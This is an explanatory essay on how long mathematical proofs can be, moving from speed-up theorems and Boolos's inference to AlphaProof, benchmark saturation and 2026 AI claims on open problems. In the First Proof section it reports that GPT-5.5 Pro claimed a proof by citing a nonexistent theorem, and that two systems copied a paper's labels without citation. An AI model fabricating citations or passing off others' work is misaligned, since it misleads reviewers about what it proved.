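Searching by length is especially hopeless because some short theorems have only very long proofs. No program can compute even a very generous limit on the length of the shortest proof from the length of the theorem. If a program could compute a function f such that every theorem of ZFC with n symbols has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols, another program could determine whether any given statement is a theorem.

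1. It counts the symbols in the statement and computes f(n).
2. It checks every text with fewer than f(n) symbols.
3. If one of these texts is a proof of the statement, it outputs "theorem", and otherwise "not a theorem".

This would solve the halting problem, because a program halts exactly when ZFC proves that it halts (assuming that ZFC proves no false statements of this kind). So f cannot exist. Calude and Staiger prove the same result for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic.

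For any computable limit on proof length, some theorems need longer proofs. For example, for infinitely many n, there is a theorem of n symbols whose shortest proof in ZFC is longer than a tower of n twos. Each n still has some limit, because there are only finitely many theorems of n symbols, and the longest of their shortest proofs has a finite length. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) gives such a limit, which is uncomputable because it relies on the Busy Beaver function. In decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic, a program can compute a limit.

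A theorem can need a long proof without being deep. Calude and Staiger describe a 1976 result by Juris Hartmanis, who showed how to construct infinite sets of "trivially true" theorems that need proofs as long as those of the hardest theorems in the system. The theorems are trivial in the sense that a simple program outside the system can recognise every theorem in such a set.

Mathematicians may hope that the theorems they care about have short proofs. In 1983 Joel Spencer described the assumption that short interesting theorems have short proofs, and wrote that people were only beginning to notice it might be false. Davis (1998) quotes Spencer's note in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, a post to a mailing list for logicians. A reply, *length of proofs*, offers examples from finite versions of Kruskal's theorem, which is about branching networks called trees. Each finite version asserts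 that for every k there is a number n with a certain property. Certain strong systems cannot prove this for every k at once, but they can prove it for one small k with an extremely long proof, and only with one that long.

### Stronger systems and shorter proofs

No skill can improve on the shortest proof in a given system, but a different system may have a much shorter one. Consider this statement, in which N stands for some huge number with a short description, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰:

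This statement has no proof in PA with fewer than N symbols.

Suppose PA had a proof of the statement with fewer than N symbols. PA could check that proof line by line and so prove that it exists. That would contradict the statement, which PA would also have proved, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, the statement is true and every proof of it in PA has at least N symbols. PA does have a proof, because it can check all the shorter texts one by one. But the argument in this paragraph is short, and its only extra assumption is that PA is consistent. Adding that assumption, Con(PA), as an axiom therefore drastically shortens the proofs of some old theorems, as well as producing new ones.

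Gödel announced a general theorem of this kind in 1936, comparing different orders of arithmetic. First-order arithmetic is about whole numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of whole numbers, third-order arithmetic adds sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel claimed that for any order and any computable function f, some theorem provable in that order has a proof of k steps in the next order up but needs more than f(k) steps in the original one.

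Gödel gave no proof. Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, credits later proofs to Rohit Parikh, Jan Krajíček and, in a general version, Samuel Buss. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, presents his as the first publicly known proof of Gödel's original claim, in which length is counted in steps. He gives a second proof that uses no self-referential statements, so the effect does not depend on tricks like the one above.

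ZFC contains all these orders of arithmetic, because sets of sets of numbers are ordinary objects in it. There is always a higher order, and someone who accepts ZFC can move up to it without adopting a new axiom. They only have to think of a useful set.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example that shows how this works. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets out the details. There are five premises, in which f is a function and D is some property:

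1. f(n, 1) = 2
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. 1 has the property D.
5. If x has the property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property D. The obvious way to prove this is to start from 1 and apply the fifth premise repeatedly until one reaches f(5, 5), but that would take an enormous number of steps. The premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos. f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is much larger.

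First-order logic can make statements about all objects but not about all collections of objects. Boolos proved that in a standard first-order system, any proof of the conclusion from the five premises has at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is too many for anyone to write down.

If the proof can also refer to collections, it fits on a page. Call a collection inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. Let N be the collection of all objects that belong to every inductive collection. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. By premises 4 and 5, the objects with property D form an inductive collection, so everything in N has property D. It remains to show that f(5, 5) is in N.

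- First take f(1, y). By premise 1, f(1, 1) is 2, which is in N. By premise 2, if f(1, y) is in N, so is f(1, y + 1). The values of y for which f(1, y) is in N therefore form an inductive collection, which includes all of N.
- Now suppose that, for some x, f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then the same holds for x + 1. By premise 1, f(x + 1, 1) is 2. By premise 3, f(x + 1, y + 1) is f(x, z), where z is f(x + 1, y), so if z is in N, f(x, z) is too.
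- The values of x for which this works therefore also form an inductive collection, which includes all of N. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5).

The proof never calculates f(5, 5), and a proof for f(100, 100) would be hardly any longer. The whole saving comes from defining N and asking the right question about it. Lemmas alone would not have been enough, because, as *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains, the lemma one needs is about all properties, and first-order logic cannot express it. (ZFC is technically a first-order system too, but its axioms provide sets, so the short proof works there.)

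*Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of this proof a program could find. Automated theorem provers that allow statements about collections could not solve the problem unaided. The researchers then supplied definitions of an inductive collection and of the property that f(x, y) belongs to every such collection. With these, several provers found a short proof and generated the necessary lemmas. When the researchers combined the definitions into a single hint, a prover called E needed only a few milliseconds. *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team later automated the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, where people again had to supply the definitions. A language model would be hard to test fairly in the same way, since Boolos's definitions have been in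 print since 1987.

Even definitions that only abbreviate can save an enormous amount of space. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, defined the number 1 using more basic symbols and suggested that writing it out in full would take tens of thousands of them. Mathias (2002) calculated in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* that it would take the number of symbols given in the title.

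### Two hundred terabytes

The only known proofs of some real theorems are very long. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains a Pythagorean triple. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

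There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to divide the numbers up to 7,825 into two groups. That count has 2,356 digits, so checking the divisions one by one was impossible. Heule and his colleagues removed numbers that could not affect the result and split the problem into a million cases. They then used a program that rules out many divisions at once by working out which other choices each choice forces. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or 35,000 hours of processor time. Human judgement still mattered, because the researchers had estimated 300,000 hours before they tuned the rule for choosing where to split.

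The resulting proof fills almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second group rebuilt the proof and checked it with a formally verified program. This took 2,608 days of processor time. The theorem is almost certainly true if the translation into logic is right, but Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this type as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view.

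A person can follow the last step. In every permitted division of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot join either group. But the only known proof that those four numbers are always divided this way is the enormous case analysis. Heule and his colleagues ask whether there is a proof that a person could read, or whether theirs is about the best possible.

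### Long proofs and hidden proofs

If a theorem has a short proof that is hard to find, a better reasoner may find it when others cannot. For example, Paolo Ruffini needed 500 pages to argue that equations of degree five or higher have no general solution in radicals, and Niels Henrik Abel later did it in nine, as Calude and Staiger mention. But if a theorem's shortest proof in ZFC has more symbols than the universe has particles, no reasoner can write out a proof without going beyond ZFC.

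There may not always be short proofs that are hard to find. Gödel raised the question in a letter to von Neumann in 1956. In modern terms, if P = NP, some method can find any proof of n symbols in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Levin's universal search would then already be such a method, apart from its constant factor. If the power and the constant were small, finding a proof would be little harder than reading one, and a better reasoner would have an advantage mainly in deciding what to prove. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but Levin writes that "we have no idea" how hard search problems of this kind are.

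The speed-up theorem implies that, for a reasoner that works only with numbers and sets of numbers, there are theorems whose proofs are too long for it ever to finish, but that another reasoner could prove in a page by using sets of sets. The same is true at every higher order, so this advantage has no upper limit. Both reasoners accept ZFC, and the second adds definitions, lemmas and shorter proofs. It is less clear how often such a gap matters for problems that people work on, since Boolos designed his example to have one.

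For an open problem, we usually can't tell in advance whether the shortest proof is long or just hard to find. Once someone has found a proof, a program could in principle determine whether a shorter one exists by checking every shorter text. For the Pythagorean triples problem, it would have to check every possible text of up to 200 terabytes.

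## What did olympiad and benchmark results show about the room above human level?

Searching through every possible proof fails because almost all of the candidate texts are useless. Mathematicians find proofs because they have some sense of which lines are worth writing, and AI systems have recently learned something similar. One of the best documented is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025).

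### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof treats proving as a single-player game, with Lean enforcing the rules. A position is the facts available so far and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command to Lean such as starting an induction or simplifying an equation. Lean rejects any tactic that does not work. The game ends when no goals are left and Lean's kernel has accepted the whole proof. Each move subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better.

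A neural network chooses the moves. For any position, it suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. It first learned from a large body of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 examples of what people had done at particular points in Lean proofs. Its suggestions guide a search through a tree of positions. At each position, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

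Q + c × P × √N / (n + 1).

Q is close to 1 if few steps seem to remain after the tactic, and P reflects the probability the network assigns to the tactic. N counts how often the search has tried any tactic from this position, n counts how often it has tried this one, and c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A tactic with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6 that the search has already tried 96 times scores 0.56. Another, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.1, has been tried only four times and scores 0.60, so the search tries it next. The search therefore still tries unlikely tactics, but far less often than a blind search would.

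AlphaZero, the earlier DeepMind program on which AlphaProof is modelled, learned chess and Go by playing against itself from the opening position. Mathematics has no opening position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. Shortly before the 2024 olympiad, the translator's first attempt was right for only 60% of a test set of olympiad problems. But AlphaProof can still practise on a wrong translation, because it is a definite statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

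The main training then repeated a simple cycle:

1. A scheduler picked a statement, preferring new ones and those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others.
2. It told AlphaProof at random either to prove the statement or to disprove it.
3. If Lean accepted the result, the network trained on the steps that had led to it. Failed attempts were discarded.

AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by repeating what earned a reward. The training took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's AI chips. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 rounds of search each, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. This is headroom in the strict sense, because the improvement came from choosing better moves rather than searching longer.

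AlphaProof also trains while it works on the hardest problems. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof practises on these alongside the original. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to students to try a related problem when stuck.

They tested the system on 258 past olympiad problems, leaving out geometry:

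| Average processor time per problem | Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | search | 33.2% |
| 12 hours | search | 43.7% |
| 50 days | training on variants | 53.9% |
| 500 days | training on variants | 58.3% |

Searching for 360 times as long added about ten percentage points, and ten times as much training on variants added fewer than five.

### What a checker adds

Most subjects have nothing like Lean's kernel. Training a system to write good history essays requires people to grade them. People are slow and disagree with one another, and a system that learns from their grades may learn to please them instead of getting the history right. The kernel applies the same standard to millions of proof attempts, and persuasive writing has no effect on it.

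Checking a proof also doesn't require anyone to know it in advance. A system rewarded for any valid proof can therefore improve by finding proofs that nobody has written, whereas training only to imitate human proofs doesn't directly push a system to surpass their authors. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human player in the same way, because the rules determine who has won.

Checking only the final answer is easier than checking a proof, but it can give credit for guesses. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025), which presents a set of olympiad-level problems, gives the example of a model that assumes without justification that a problem is symmetrical. The assumption may well lead to the right number, but a Lean proof that relied on it would fail.

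A proof checker is seriously limited as a training signal because it rewards only proofs of statements that someone has supplied. AlphaProof received no reward for producing useful definitions or interesting questions.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get nine hours over two days.

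In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had together solved four of that year's six olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, graded its proofs by the official rules and gave them full marks.

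AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the students in some ways. It needed two to three days for each problem it solved, and experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong ones for one problem, but only 7% for another. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

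A year later, an OpenAI model scored 35 points, enough for gold, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. Three former medallists graded its answers for the company. A Google DeepMind system also scored 35, graded by the contest's own coordinators. Both systems solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

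In 2026, two companies claimed full marks, which 7 of the 666 human contestants achieved.

The contest cannot measure further improvement, because a system that could solve much harder problems would also score 42. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how a system compares with professional mathematicians, because the organisers already have solutions to every problem and choose problems that a gifted teenager can solve in an hour or two without university mathematics.

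### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built FrontierMath to be much harder. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4 as unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed. Tier 4 is the hardest. A separate FrontierMath collection consists of unsolved problems.

Tier 4 had 50 problems when it came out in July 2025, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

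The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, since a right answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. The corrections could explain most of the rise only if Tier 4 had far more errors than the other tiers.

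Tier 4 lasted about fourteen months, but this is very weak evidence about whether mathematics itself can run out. The test has 43 problems, and a system that solves them all gets the highest possible score whether the rest of mathematics holds endless harder problems or none.

Researchers have responded by writing more tests. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists several at research level, including one with 100 questions from 49 mathematicians. Each question has a single definite answer, so this test also has a maximum score.

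### First Proof

For the First Proof project, the mathematicians Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) published ten questions in February 2026 that had come up in their current research. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results needed to prove larger ones. The mathematicians had already answered all ten but kept the answers encrypted for a week.

In the organisers' own trials, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but The Sociable reports that only two survived expert review. OpenAI then spent a week on the problems with a model it was still training, and said that at least five of its proofs, later six, were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

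Nobody formally graded this round, and OpenAI's attempt involved some human help. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying it sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and calls this a breach of the rules. The count of five or six is therefore OpenAI's own estimate of what a model could do with occasional advice.

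The organisers ran the tests themselves for the second round, in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report the results in *First Proof Second Batch*. Four systems each had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts reviewed the answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was correct or had only errors so minor that an expert could fix them without a second review.

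OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro passed on five of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil passed on six. ProofCouncil is a harness, a program that calls AI models many times and checks their work, and it mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro. Server errors kept it from answering another problem, which GPT-5.5 Pro had solved by itself. For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave a passing answer.

These problems were probably harder for AI than typical lemmas. The organisers had tested candidate problems on several leading models in April, and those models solved none of the ten in the final set.

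The mathematicians who contributed the problems also described how difficult they were, before seeing any AI answers. For six of the problems they gave a length of time:

| Problem | Time for human mathematicians | Systems that passed, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 |
| Computability theory | several days | 3 |
| Metric geometry | about two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
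| Von Neumann algebras | two or three weeks (estimate for a strong graduate student) | 0 |
| Random partial differential equations | four to five weeks | 1 |
| Lattice theory | four to five months | 2 |

The last problem took two mathematicians months of serious effort, but two AI systems solved it in a day with proofs that the referees considered essentially flawless. The metric geometry problem took Larry Guth far less time, but no system made substantial progress on it. GPT-5.5 Pro claimed to prove it by citing a theorem that does not exist in the Guth paper it cited and that amounted to the statement to be proved.

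In June the same AI system could solve one problem far faster than specialists and make no progress on another that specialists found easier. It is therefore misleading to describe AI systems as simply above or below human level in mathematics.

The systems did best where a similar result was already in the literature. Richard Schwartz adapted his problem from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years before he proved it. Three systems solved his version by translating his published proof, and two of them reused the paper's labels without citing it. But ProofCouncil's solution to the problem on random equations used a new approach, and one of its intermediate results was somewhat stronger than the corresponding human one.

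On 14 October, First Proof (2026) published the results of its third round. The organisers now allowed problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, up from five in February and eight in June, and deducted points for wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and ProofCouncil solved nine. Together, the systems solved all ten. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the models ProofCouncil now uses. A system based on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and reviewers generally found it less capable than the leading model of the previous December.

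The October problems differed from those in June, and each round had only ten, so the rise from five to seven could be partly luck. The larger change was that every October problem was solved by at least one system, while in June no system had come close on the metric geometry problem.

Spending more on computation still helped. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about fifty times GPT-6 Astra's $36, and solved two more problems. The writing still had weaknesses. The reviewers thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for exposition.

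First Proof is harder to use up than FrontierMath because mathematicians keep producing new lemmas. But each round still has a top score of ten out of ten, and contributors must already have a proof of each problem. Full marks would mean that a system could prove results the contributors had already proved, perhaps much faster and at lower cost. Testing whether it can prove things they can't would require open problems.

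### What people expected

Some published judgements about AI and mathematics were out of date within months. Hubert and colleagues' November 2025 paper still describes the IMO as out of reach for large language models, four months after OpenAI's model reached the gold-medal standard. In February 2026, Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and co-founder of First Proof, wrote that leading models given a single attempt still failed on most of its questions, as the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported. In June, GPT-5.5 Pro passed on half of a new set of questions with one attempt at each, and in October its successor solved seven out of ten.

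The press was similarly cautious in June. Nature reported that the AI systems had fallen short of top mathematicians, and Scientific American ran the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. These were fair descriptions of the results at the time but would have been bad forecasts, since ProofCouncil solved nine problems four months later.

Predictions about particular problems did better. Schwartz expected that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate it, and three systems did the second. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction for their problem and a 40–50% chance of verifying it properly. No system passed, though the referees thought one answer had made real progress, and a single failure at those odds doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

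Hubert and colleagues also expected the move from contests to research to be especially hard, because research involves building theories with new concepts as well as solving problems. These tests cannot settle whether they were right. Within a year, AI systems were solving many research problems that other people had stated. But Abouzaid and his co-organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, and in June they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can find them.

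## What have AI systems done with open problems, and where do they still fail?

A problem listed as unsolved can test whether an AI system can prove things that mathematicians cannot, as long as it really is unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts.

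Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear up many of the obscure problems on his site, leaving "a core of interesting, difficult problems" to show the limits of our knowledge (quoted in Quanta Magazine). On 16 April 2026 he published a list of ten leading Erdős problems, partly because recent AI announcements had led some people to think that all Erdős problems were trivial puzzles nobody had tried. The list included the unit distance problem, which experts had studied intensively. An AI system solved it five weeks after the list was published (vzocca, 2026, *A Discovery by Accident?*).

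### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has four others at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs. A finer grid can give more pairs. If the spacing is 1/5, going three steps across and four steps up also covers a distance of exactly 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². Almost every point then has twelve others at distance 1, so there are about 6n pairs.

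Finer grids with well-chosen spacing give still larger multiples of n. The multiple grows without limit as n does, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points does substantially better. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements that do. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), they have n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for some fixed δ above zero. However small δ is, n^δ exceeds the multiple that any square grid achieves once n is large enough.

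In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a formula that refutes the Jacobian conjecture of 1939 and thanked the company's model Fable for it. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn coordinates into new coordinates using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has a polynomial inverse, because the map to (x, y − x²) undoes it. The conjecture was that every polynomial map that passes a certain test involving derivatives has a polynomial inverse.

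A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but the formula alone does not show whether the model found it by insight or by an efficient search. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, a First Proof organiser, as saying that the solution had not changed his view of what AI can do. He said there are a great many polynomials, and that checking them is hard for people but not for machines.

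### Ten results in August

At the start of August, OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to the company, no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade, and each solution cost less than $2,000 at an existing model's prices (Willison, 2026).

One result concerns groups of people in which every pair is assigned one of k colours. The problem is to find the largest group in which no three people have the same colour for all three of their pairs. With two colours, the largest such group has five people. An extra colour always allows a group twice as large, because two copies of the old group can be combined by giving the new colour to every pair with one person in each copy. The maximum size therefore grows at least as fast as 2ᵏ. The new result, reported in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten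 Major Open Mathematics Problems*, is that the maximum size eventually exceeds cᵏ for every fixed number c, which answers Erdős problem 183.

Another result is about a game in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other, though they may share quantum particles whose measurements are linked. If the players cannot be certain of winning one round, their chance of winning n simultaneous rounds falls as n increases. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that it falls at least as fast as some power of n, for example 1/n, but he could not prove that it falls exponentially, for example as 0.9ⁿ. For 100 rounds, 1/n is 1% and 0.9ⁿ is less than 0.003%.

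OpenAI's model proved the exponential version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the model's proof begins where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that specialists in two other fields probably know between them. A month earlier, he had given the problem to GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

OpenAI released Lean proofs with the results. noze pointed out that a reader who trusts Lean needs to check only twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, but that peer review had not yet begun. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and said it had not spent much on each. Willison noted that OpenAI did not reveal how many failed attempts it had paid for.

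### Elliptic curves of high rank

An equation such as y² = x³ − 2 defines an elliptic curve. Number theorists study its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that touches the curve at (3, 5) meets it again at (129/100, 383/1000), and further lines produce infinitely many more rational points. On this curve, all of them come from (3, 5). Some other curves need several independent starting points, and the number needed is called the rank.

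Elliptic curves of large rank are very hard to find. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) reports that Alpöge, the cryptographer Ava Howell and an internal version of Claude reached 30 on 20 August 2026 and 31 three days later. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reproduces a fairly simple prompt asking for a curve and 30 independent rational points on it. A computer can check such an answer without relying on Claude.

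In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran an item headlined "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI’s current limits". One limit is that finding a curve with a record rank cannot show that ranks can grow forever. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank, and proving that there is none would take a theorem about infinitely many curves.

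### Navier-Stokes

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A long-standing question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, meaning that it breaks down in a finite time, for instance because its speed grows without limit. A much simpler equation shows how such a breakdown can happen. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own square. At time t it is 1/(1 − t), so it reaches 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and at time 1 it has no value.

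The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The institute's official description accepts an example of breakdown in which a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI announced such an example on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found it using a non-public model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the search took about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying the result in Lean took another 17. If every agent worked for the full 88 hours, the search took about 100 years of agent time.

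According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI put millions of dollars of computing into the Millennium problems, and says it did so only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on Navier-Stokes themselves. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data, using their ideas and spending some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies the allegations. Even by its own account, OpenAI had reason to believe that a solution was within reach, which makes it easier to justify spending so much on one problem.

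Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed analysis. An example with an external force also leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had claimed to show that it can.

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The numbers below come from their paper, with percentages converted to approximate counts.

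| | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Claimed full solutions | 234 |
| Solutions of special cases | 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 156 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |

The 722 manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Quanta's column gives 377 results, but the other reports give 372 families.

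Reports also differ on how many of the problems have Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127, or 34%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives about 42%, which is probably the better figure because it comes from OpenAI's own repository. Either way, most of the results had no complete formal proof. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements for the rest matched the original problems.

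OpenAI told Scientific American that almost every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised people to treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the prompt required a full solution even if the problem was open.

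The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That average leaves out the problems on which the model made no progress. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each published result cost nearly eleven times as much, or about $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap by the standards of academic research.

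Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts. Papers by human mathematicians often need corrections too, but OpenAI's papers depend heavily on one another. For example, the proof that no program can decide which equations have solutions in fractions is 62 pages long and relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October.

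Some of the results are faster methods of calculation, an area where experts have misjudged the limits before. The textbook way to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ multiplications. OpenAI's model has reportedly found a method that needs roughly n^2.25. The release also includes a faster method for multiplying very long whole numbers, where thezvi writes that few people would have predicted any improvement. Neither method is practical yet.

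### The Riemann hypothesis

The result that drew the most attention was about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread out. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always 1/2. OpenAI's October paper proves that it is never above 7/8 and, by symmetry, never below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows.

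An error bound with exponent 7/8 is much weaker than one with exponent 1/2. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. For x = 10²⁴, the actual count is about 1.8 × 10²². The October result limits the formula's error to roughly x^(7/8), or 10²¹, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly √x, or 10¹².

Alpöge started serious work on the full hypothesis that same day, 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He and Claude made the decisive advance on 15 November and reached a more general result the next day. He announced it on 20 November.

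He built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler part of mathematics. There the problem is to prove an upper limit on how many solutions certain equations have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used derivatives to check for repeated zeros, but a whole number such as 12 has no derivative.

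Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to do the same job for whole numbers, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*). He took his description of Claude's part from a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". So he did not fully understand the finished proof, but he chose the direction and supplied part of the method, which is quite different from giving a model one prompt and waiting three hours.

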